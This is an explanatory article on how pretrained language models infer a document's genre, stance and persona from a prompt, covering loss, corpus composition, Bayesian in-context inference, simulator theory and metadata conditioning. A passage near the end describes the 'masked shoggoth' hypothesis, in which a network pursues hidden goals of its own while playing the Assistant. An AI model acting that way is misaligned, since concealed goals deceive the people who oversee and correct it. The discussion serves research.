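# Fact and fiction in language model pretraining: how models infer a prompt's genre, and how much fine-tuning changes this

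## Base models and the text they are trained on

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a document and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It can keep writing indefinitely by picking one piece, adding it to the end and repeating the computation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have gone through several kinds of training. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing documents such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining.

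A base model continues documents such as encyclopedia articles, novels, court reports, and jokes about court reports. Few of these are labeled by type, so the model has to infer what sort of document it is continuing from the prompt, the text a user supplies. A continuation that fits the prompt perfectly may still be false. How often that happens depends first on what pretraining rewards and what the documents contain.

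### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual way of choosing them, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 chunks according to how often they occur. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take four or five. Token counts therefore depend on the vocabulary as well as the text, so counts from two projects are only roughly comparable. For this reason, *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, gives the size of its corpus in words and characters.

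During pretraining the model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that this token would have received a higher probability. The quantity it tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

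$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the real next token. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong guess costs a lot.

A prediction counts as "correct" if it matches how the document continued, whether or not the continuation is true. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". If the model cannot tell the documents apart, it gets the lowest loss by giving Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, for an average loss of about 0.61 per prediction (using natural logarithms). A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would have an average loss of about 1.39, so training would push it to give Sydney, the wrong answer, a higher probability. Truth affects the loss only indirectly, to the extent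 that documents that begin in a certain way tend to be accurate.

The model's loss could be much lower than 0.61 if earlier text showed which documents were the "Sydney" ones. For example, if all the "Sydney" documents were joke quizzes and all the others were atlases, a model that could recognise a joke quiz would bring its loss close to zero. The loss therefore rewards recognising kinds of documents, even though this is not an explicit training objective.

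*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what a model learns as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of stored replies. Each output is one sample from that distribution. Users can influence the sampling, most commonly through the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, which is still only the most likely one for that sort of text.

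### Genre, stance, topic and persona

"Kind of document" covers four things. Topic is what a text is about. Genre is the category of writing it belongs to, such as a news report, a novel or a forum post. Stance is the attitude of its apparent author, who may be sincere, joking, partisan or careless about truth. Persona is the character or author whose words the model is predicting at a given point. The four texts below are all about pigeons but differ in genre, stance and persona.

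| Genre | Opening | Stance | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | "The rock dove (*Columba livia*) is the wild ancestor of the domestic pigeon." | Sincere and careful | An anonymous editor |
| Short story | "The pigeon came back on the third morning with a key tied to its leg, and Marta knew whose door it opened." | Storytelling, with no claim that any of it happened | A narrator |
| Satire | "City pigeons vote to strike over declining quality of dropped chips" | Joking, with a straight face | A mock reporter |
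| Forum rant | "can we PLEASE talk about the pigeons on platform 4, the council is feeding them on purpose" | Sincere, angry, careless about facts | A fed-up commuter |

Suppose each text continued by stating how long a pigeon lives. The encyclopedia would give a realistic figure, and the story would give whatever figure the plot needed. The satire might mention a retirement age, and the commuter would probably write "forever". All four are good predictions of how their documents continue, but only the first is very useful to someone who wants to know how long pigeons live.

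The four properties can also vary separately. Satire is a genre because it has its own sites and columns, but it borrows the headlines and layout of news and often differs from news in little besides stance. Persona can change within a single document. When Marta speaks, the model has to predict her words, and she may be lying.

Researchers who sort training data draw part of the same distinction. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses 24 labels for a web page's topic and another 24 for its format, meaning its style, intent and venue. Format is close to genre. The overlap between the two sets was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that topic gives no information about format and 1 means that it determines format. When the researchers grouped pages automatically by similarity of content, the groups followed topic (0.46 on the same scale) far more than format (0.13). Genre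 is evidently separate from topic, and a generic measure of similarity mostly misses it. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents, also labels subject and type of page separately. None of the 24 formats is satire, though, and neither set of labels records stance, so the counts that follow cannot show how much of the web is joking or careless.

### What a training corpus contains

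Commercial developers keep most of the detail private. According to Barolo, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose little beyond the size of the corpus, its main sources and the date at which it ends. The best evidence comes from open projects, above all Olmo 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published the training data along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list the sources of its 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens:

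- web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web: 76.1%
- academic PDFs: 13.6%
- program code: 6.9%
- web pages with mathematical content: 2.6%
- papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format for science: 0.9%
- Wikipedia and Wikibooks: 0.04%

The list has no entry for novels or newspapers, so any fiction and journalism Olmo 3 was trained on must have come almost entirely from the web pages. The team started with 252.6 billion pages and removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages and many duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. It then sorted these by topic and by an automatic quality score, but not by format, so nobody directly set the genre make-up of the training data.

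Developers of earlier corpora deliberately included books. Roland and So (2026) observe in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that the most popular training datasets since the first GPT have included substantial collections of novels. They write that engineers commonly believe fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations, and that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. Meta trained its first Llama model on 177 GB of books, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026).

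Wettig and colleagues estimated each genre's share of web text. They had large language models label about a million pages, trained a small classifier to imitate the labels, and ran it over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. The classifier agreed with the largest model on 92% of the pages whose format that model had labeled confidently. The first column of figures below gives the shares in that corpus. The other two give the shares when developers keep only the pages that score highest on one of two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu scores educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations.

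| Format | Share of web corpus (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM-fasttext (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge article (Wikipedia and similar) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
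| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Much of the remainder is commercial or navigational, with product pages alone at 11.5%. Creative writing, which covers stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, makes up 1.9%, a small share but a large amount of text. If the same share held for the 4.5 trillion web tokens in Olmo 3, the model would have been trained on around 86 billion tokens of creative writing, compared with 2.5 billion from the dedicated Wikipedia and Wikibooks source. This estimate is rough because Olmo 3 went through different filters, and filtering for quality also changes the mix of genres. One filter cuts the share of creative writing by about a third, and another nearly triples it. FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of reference articles.

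A second count uses the linguists' term register, meaning a variety of text tied to a situation of use. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, treat it as roughly what computer scientists call genre. They report the following amounts for the English part of HPLT v2, a large public web collection:

| Register | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Informational description (wikis, information sites) | 695 |
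| Narrative (news, blogs) | 545 |
| of which news | 404 |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | 416 |
| Discussion forums | 314 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 20 |

A document can carry several labels, so these figures cannot be summed to a total or converted into shares. In both counts, news and forum discussion are very large and similar in size. This count has no separate category for fiction. The pattern may be similar outside English. In the Romanian corpus used for *Neurograf v1*, web text makes up 88.9% of the words, institutional and administrative text 9.1%, and literary and encyclopedic text together 2.0%.

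The mix of training text affects what a model can do. Myntti and colleagues trained small models (1.71 billion parameters), most of them on a single register, and compared their scores on standard tests. The model trained on unsorted web text beat every single-register model. Training on news alone gave surprisingly poor results, while opinion gave surprisingly good ones. Narrative text helped with questions about social situations but did little for science. None of these tests measured whether the models could tell one register from another.

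Storytelling is also far more widespread than fiction. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an earlier open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, on features such as conflict and focalization (how far a passage presents events through one character's eyes). Reddit posts and the old books of Project Gutenberg both scored high on these two features and lower on anchoring events in a definite time, while Wikipedia showed the reverse. The sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the corpus is narrative, but it can be used to compare sources. By these measures, a Reddit post about a bad week at work resembles a novel more than an encyclopedia, though the events may well be real. A model that inferred fiction from first-person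 narration and conflict would often be wrong.

Texts also vary within a single source. Johnson and colleagues found that Reddit posts vary slightly more than the sample as a whole, and Wikipedia articles considerably less. The source is therefore a good guide to how a Wikipedia article will read, but a much weaker guide for a Reddit post.

### One prompt, two models

In December 2025, the French company Mistral AI released Ministral-3-8B in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page by University of New Mexico faculty fellows, compares the two versions' responses to the same four prompts at a temperature of 0.1. One prompt was "List three causes of World War I."

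The base model continued the prompt as a page from a homework-help site. It produced usernames for the person asking and the person answering, a timestamp from November 2013, a heading that announced one answer, and an invitation to add another, but the quoted output names no cause of the war. This is a reasonable prediction, since a bare instruction like that on the web is often somebody's homework. Across the four prompts, the instruct version instead addressed the user directly and organized its answers with headings, bold type and numbered lists. The topic stayed the same, but the genre changed from a homework site to a chat reply, and the persona changed from a stranger with a username to the Assistant, the character that later training teaches a model to produce.

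The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training, because the prompts also differed. The base model received the bare sentence, whereas the instruct model received it inside a chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's words from the model's. The template alone is a strong hint about genre.

A model like the second one is trained in several stages. Pretraining comes first and, together with the rest of base-model training, took over 90% of the compute for Olmo 3. Midtraining follows. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills, such as mathematics. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for it and then added a short stage on long documents. Post-training turns the result into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but in example conversations.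 In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and a score for each determines how its parameters change. The term "fine-tuning" covers any further training of a pretrained model. Lin stresses that fine-tuning alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and does not add a detachable filter.

The distinction between base models and assistants has become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data, and the classifier that scored the quality of its web pages was trained partly on chatbot conversations. A recent model released as "base" may already have been trained on many documents in which an assistant answers a question.

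## How a model infers the kind of document from a prompt

Pretraining rewards a model for recognising what kind of document it is reading. Probability theory describes exactly how an ideal predictor would do this, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Real networks may or may not do something similar.

### The mixture formula

Suppose every document in a corpus belongs to one genre $g$. The probability of the next token is then

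$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{g} p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, g)\; p(g \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The factor $p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, g)$ is the prediction that a specialist in one genre would make, for example someone who reads only news and knows how news reports continue. The factor $p(g \mid \text{prompt})$ is the weight on that specialist, meaning the probability that a document with this opening belongs to genre $g$. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

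$$p(g \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid g)\; p(g).$$

Here $p(g)$ is the prior, the genre's share of all documents, and $p(\text{prompt} \mid g)$ is the likelihood, how often documents of that genre begin with the prompt. The weights must sum to 1, so only the ratios between likelihoods matter.

Suppose a prompt opens with a talking fox addressing a planning committee. Suppose also that the corpus is 60% news, 30% novels and 10% satire, and that this opening is 50 times as likely in a novel, and 100 times as likely in satire, as in a news report.

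| Genre | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Novel | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 59% |
| Satire | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 39% |

The posterior is each genre's weight after reading the prompt. The novel has a higher posterior than satire, even though the fox fits satire better, because novels are three times as common as satire in this corpus.

These weights can change a prediction greatly. Suppose 80% of news reports with this opening go on to reveal a person in a fox costume, as do 2% of novels and 1% of satires. The chance of a costume is then about 3% with the posterior weights, compared with 49% with the prior weights.

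Further sentences sharpen the estimate. Each one multiplies the current weights by its own likelihoods, shown in brackets in the order news, novel, satire.

| Text so far | News | Novel | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox addresses the committee | 2% | 59% | 39% |
| Then: "A spokesman for the hens declined to comment." (1 : 2 : 40) | 0.1% | 7% | 93% |
| Then: "The motion to rename the henhouse a visitor centre passed by nine votes to two." (1 : 3 : 15) | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
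| Or, straight after the fox: "She had not spoken in public since the winter her brother drowned." (1 : 30 : 1) | 0.1% | 98% | 2% |

Many weak cues can together be strong evidence of a document's genre. If a prompt contains ten independent cues, each twice as likely in satire as in a novel, the odds that it is satire rather than a novel rise by a factor of about 1,000.

The model's own output counts as evidence in the same way, because each sampled token becomes part of the prompt for the next prediction. If the model writes a novelistic sentence after the fox, the weight on "novel" rises and the next sentence is more likely to be novelistic too. An ideal predictor run many times on the fox prompt would therefore produce mostly recognisable novels and satires, in a ratio of about 59 to 39, and few blends of the two.

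The formula holds for any perfect predictor of a mixed corpus, however the predictor works, so good predictions alone can't show that a network has an internal estimate of genre. The formula also holds if $g$ stands for another unstated property of the text, such as its author, stance or date.

### The theory of Xie and colleagues

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this formula to explain how GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. This ability is called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". The paper proposes that GPT-3 had been trained on many short biographies, which tend to move from name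 to nationality to occupation. According to this explanation, GPT-3 had to recognise a biography from its first words to predict the rest well, and it recognised the pattern in the prompt's examples in the same way.

The paper calls the hidden property of a document its concept, written $\theta$. In the theory, each document is generated by drawing a concept from a prior and then running a hidden Markov model, a text generator that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states, so the corpus is a mixture of hidden Markov models. A prompt consists of $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, and all the examples share one concept $\theta^*$.

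The difficulty is that such a prompt looks like no real document. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues had to show that inference still settles on the right concept, and they needed several assumptions:

- The model matches the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in the pretraining data.
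- The delimiter does not strongly favour a wrong concept.
- Each example starts roughly as text after a delimiter would start under $\theta^*$.
- The prompt is not impossible under $\theta^*$.

The proof compares each rival concept $\theta$ with the true one through the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

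The rival's weight relative to $\theta^*$ gets multiplied by $e^{\,n r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, that factor shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, just as news dropped out of the fox example. This happens if the following condition holds for every rival:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \| \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up, token by token, how differently the two concepts predict an example (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between two probability distributions). The right side bounds the confusion that the joins cause. When this condition holds, the model's top prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. If some rival is too similar to $\theta^*$ to satisfy the condition, the extra error still falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ under some further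 assumptions. Confusing such concepts adds little error because they make similar predictions.

To test the theory on trained networks, the team built a synthetic data set called GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 12-layer one 81%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%.

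When the team trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. They didn't help after training on random token transitions either, so the training documents need a consistent hidden structure as well as variety. The model also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from its training data.

### Testing the premises

Applied to genre, the argument has four premises:

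1. The corpus mixes many genres, mostly without labels.
2. A document's genre helps to predict its later tokens.
3. A model that infers genre from the earlier tokens therefore gets a lower loss.
4. Training finds a model that does this.

The training data clearly mixes genres, since Wettig and colleagues counted blogs, news, forums and reference pages in it. The formula simplifies by assigning each document exactly one genre, but a Reddit post can be both a memoir and a complaint. Finer categories can account for such cases, though they may not match the genres people have names for.

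How much genre helps with prediction varies between sources, as the contrast between Wikipedia and Reddit showed, and within a single text. Halfway through a novel, a predictor could do well by imitating the last few paragraphs, without identifying the text as a novel. Genre helps most in predicting something that has not appeared yet, such as the spokesman for the hens.

The claim about loss has a short proof. The mixture's probability for a whole document is a sum over genres, so it is at least as large as the term for the document's true genre. Taking logarithms gives

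$$-\log p(\text{document}) \le -\log p(\text{document} \mid g) - \log p(g).$$

The left side is the ideal predictor's total loss on the document. The first term on the right is the loss of a specialist who knew the genre from the start. For satire, with a prior of 0.1, the difference is at most 2.3 (in natural logarithms) over the entire document, however long it is. Now consider a predictor that never updates its weights, and a word with probability 0.5 in satire and 0.05 in the other two genres. That predictor gives the word a probability of 0.095 and loses about 1.7 relative to the specialist. Two such words already cost more than ideal inference costs over the whole document. (Labelling each document with its source would remove even the 2.3.)

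A model also achieves lower loss by inferring the kind of document quickly. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the summed next-token loss equals the length of a compressed encoding of the text, in which a predictor that has learned from everything so far encodes each new piece. A predictor that adapts after two sentences produces a shorter encoding than one that needs ten. But equal loss does not guarantee equally good inference. In GINC, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but differed slightly in average accuracy.

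The weakest premise is that training finds such a solution. Mathematics can't establish this, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a small and unusually clean case, an "incoherent encyclopedia" written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten propositions by one author, and no article states its author's type.

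Andreas trained an LSTM on these articles and had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This last result matters most because it shows that the state affects what the network writes, whereas a classifier can detect information that the network never uses.

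Language models trained on real text can also learn to track a writer's stance. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted high or low ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing this unit at one extreme or the other made the model generate positive or negative reviews.

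For transformers, the most precise evidence comes from artificial tasks whose correct posterior is known. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers reproduce the exact posterior when they have to eliminate hypotheses or track a hidden state. Both tasks resemble narrowing down a prompt's genre, though the paper excludes the general problem of choosing between statistical models. Results were less consistent in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), where a transformer nearly matched the best possible classifier on one task (83.0% against 84.0%) but fell about six points short on another (78.3% against 84.6%).

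There is also some theory about why training might produce this kind of inference. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that, given suitable internal states, two more transformer blocks are enough to approximate Bayesian prediction over tasks seen in training. The proof covers what the architecture can express, while the evidence that training reaches such a solution is experimental. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), training trades loss against complexity, so models use simple strategies early and switch to a more complex one once its lower loss outweighs the added complexity. If that carries over to genre, a model should learn to recognise common genres before rare ones, and might never learn to distinguish a genre with only a handful of documents.

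Evidence from models of ordinary text is less direct. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) shows that a linear classifier can recover a document's mixture of topics from the internal states of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. Topic, like genre, is a hidden property of the whole document, so this gives some reason to think models infer genre too. But Wettig and colleagues found that a web page's topic is a weak predictor of its format, so a model could track topic well without tracking genre well.

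### Do real models follow Bayes' rule?

Natural text offers no correct posterior to compare with, but exact Bayesian inference has consequences that can be checked without one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence called the martingale property. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as the results of separate patients in a drug trial. After $n$ results $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the property requires that for every $k$

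$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

Suppose a model has read the results for 50 patients. It could predict the next patient's result directly, or it could first make up results for 20 more patients and then predict. The made-up results add no new information, so the two predictions should agree on average.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on simple synthetic data, with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short stretches of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way it would in Bayesian learning. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

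Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, answer a closely related objection, that transformers' predictions change with the order of the examples. They trace this sensitivity to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. They also find that the predictions are closer to the Bayesian answer than to those of a simpler rule that uses only the best-fitting hypothesis. The difference in fit is largest when there are few examples, which is also when the two rules differ most.

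Falck and colleagues are right that the models they tested do not perform exact inference. But to infer genre, a model only needs to use cues in the prompt to shift its predictions towards the right genre by very roughly the right amount, and it can do this while failing the martingale test. Sensitivity to order is also reasonable for ordinary documents, since a shuffled short story gives weaker evidence of its genre.

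Drift could still matter for long generated texts. An ideal predictor would continue a prompt that has a 39% chance of being satire as satire in 39% of runs. A model whose predictions drift as it reads its own output might produce satire in 60% of runs, or in 10%. The experiments did not involve genres, so they give no estimate of the size of this effect.

### Base models as simulators

The hidden variable can also be a person. Andreas argues that a language model infers partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations shape what it generates. In one of his examples, a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as new to the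 demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the idea using terms they credit to the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022). They call the base model and its token-sampling procedure together a simulator, and the characters that appear in its output simulacra. The simulator maintains a "superposition", a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far, rather than a single character chosen in advance. This is the mixture formula with characters in place of genres.

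Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an example. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object, then names one that fits them all at the end. If the user asks it to regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They point out that a system could avoid this by first writing down an object in hidden notes. They conclude that a base model has no authentic voice underneath its characters, so when a user provokes a chatbot into making threats, this reflects examples of people making threats in the training data rather than an entity with its own agenda.

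The idea that models simulate authors predicts more coherent text than models always produce. Andreas quotes an output whose narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls her mother always making it for her as a child. An author with consistent beliefs would not write that, though later models make such slips less often. Andreas also warns that the experiments reveal only narrow aspects of belief and intention, not general representations, and that some of the results may have a purely syntactic explanation. Much of the web also has no author in the relevant sense. A server log or an automatically generated product listing has a genre but expresses nobody's beliefs, so genre inference applies to more of the corpus than author simulation does.

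It is also unclear what evidence would refute the simulator account. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its simulacra, and any system that samples tokens and keeps no hidden notes would produce the same 20 questions result. On this reading, the account usefully describes behaviour but makes few claims about mechanism.

A more basic disagreement is whether the network has goals of its own, apart from those of the characters it simulates. In *The Persona Selection Model*, which extends the idea of simulated characters to fine-tuned assistants, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) contrast two views. In one, the network is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and only the characters have goals. In the other, which they call the masked shoggoth after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. They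 rely on the idea of simulated characters but say they are unsure how complete it is. The neutral view seems more likely for base models, because pretraining scores predictions of fixed documents, not the consequences of what the model writes. This argument is weaker for assistants, because reinforcement learning does score the model's own output.

### A report from 2040

Genre is harder to infer when the prompt is ambiguous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how one might get useful research from a purely predictive model by giving it the opening of a document that would contain such research. One example is a post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work on AI safety or an April Fools' joke. The paper suggests adding evidence that the post is serious, such as that it is still up on days other than April 1, that specialists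 have analysed it in detail, and that reliable outlets have covered it. In the mixture formula, each of these details multiplies the odds in favour of a serious document. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because a thorough parody would also include glowing reviews.

No document in the pretraining corpus was written in 2040. Those that carry that date are science fiction, forecasts, planning exercises, jokes, or documents misdated by a typing error. A model that had learned only the mixture of existing documents would continue a report dated March 2040 as one of these. But pretraining text spans many years, so a model might instead learn how documents change over time and extrapolate to 2040. *Conditioning Predictive Models* leaves both possibilities open, and guesses that models at the time mostly wrote what an author at the time would write under a future date.

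The evidence is thin and comes from early fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when the prompt set the text in the future. A related model, asked whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. This fits the idea that models treat a future date as a sign of fiction, but the pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a story about snow in New York in July and stories about midterm elections in years that had none. An ideal reader would have treated both as strong evidence against a real news report.

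Verb tense offers a more precise measurement. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). A model's implicit present is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. Across 13 base models, it fell within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. A base model given an undated prompt therefore writes roughly as if it were the year its training data ends.

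The team then tried to shift this implicit present in small fine-tuned models by stating a different current year in the prompt, testing each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After fine-tuning with prompts that stated the year, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 correctly repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked. But its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases, and its implicit present stayed between 2019 and 2030. Among the other recent models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best on tense, at 53.3%, and the rest stayed below 40%.

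A model could therefore put 2040 in the headline of a report and still write that "in 2035 there will be" an election. But the experiment stated the year in only one sentence, which is much weaker evidence than several pages of a novel set in 2040, and it does not show how a base model would handle those pages. The experiment also suggests a simpler mechanism for part of what looks like inference about documents. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which tense followed the exact words "In [year] there" in OLMo 2's training data, and the counts were close to the model's probabilities. A model could learn that pattern from four-word phrases without estimating anything about the document around them.

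## Training with the source of each document attached

Developers usually know which website a page came from, but they discard that information before training, leaving the model to infer what kind of document it is reading. Some teams have instead placed the source in front of the text. Comparing their models with models trained on the same text without labels gives an idea of what ordinary training misses.

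### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a control code, a token naming the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The user picks the code when generating text. Given the code for horror stories and the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. Given the code for reviews and the same opening, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well". In the mixture formula, the code puts all the weight on one source before the text begins.

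Pages from the open web also carried their full address, and users could prompt the model with invented ones. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister produced an article about George W. Bush when the year in the address was 2007, Barack Obama when it was 2014 and Donald Trump when it was 2018. The article for September 2007 was in the right genre and nearly the right period, but it described a fictional meeting between Bush and Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

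Control codes also let researchers estimate where a sentence came from. Keskar and colleagues computed how probable a sentence was under each code and ranked the codes by Bayes' rule, using equal priors because the real ones favoured the largest collections too heavily. For "Global warming is a lie.", a forum for unpopular opinions ranked first, followed by forums for conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations ranked first. A full stop may be some evidence about where a sentence was posted, but hardly enough to justify that change. The science forum also appeared in the ranking for "Global warming is a real phenomenon.", which illustrates the paper's warning that these rankings do not measure truth.

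### Removing the labels before the end of training

CTRL always needs a code. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found a way to train with labels and then do without them. Metadata here means information about a document, such as its web address. Their method has three parts:

1. For the first 90% of training, put the site's domain name before each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
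2. Compute the loss only on the document itself, so that training does not reward predicting the address.
3. For the last 10%, train on plain documents. This is the "cooldown".

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, with no addresses in the test prompts. Normal training on the same amount of data gave an average of 55.7% and took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so including addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Without the cooldown, a model that saw addresses until the end of training averaged only 50.3% on prompts that lacked them.

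The gain was uneven, with scores rising by 5.2 points on elementary science questions and falling by 1.6 on questions about social situations. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the ordinary model reached 37.8% just from training on the extra 80 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains at four model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and on three corpora, so luck is unlikely to explain them.

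The addresses still affected the model's output after the cooldown. On commonsense questions with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site (factmonster.com) and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Starting from Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic. It also did so, to a lesser degree, for the model trained without labels, which had presumably learned some associations from addresses in the text of ordinary web pages.

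Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. A string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" gives no hint that a page comes from an encyclopedia, but the average was again 56.7%. Marking which documents belong together is therefore enough to save data, even if the label has no meaning. Very broad labels such as "org" worked less well, at 56.2%. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%, so the groups need not be websites. Steering the model with an invented address does depend on meaning, because a random string can't suggest a particular kind of site, such as a trivia site.

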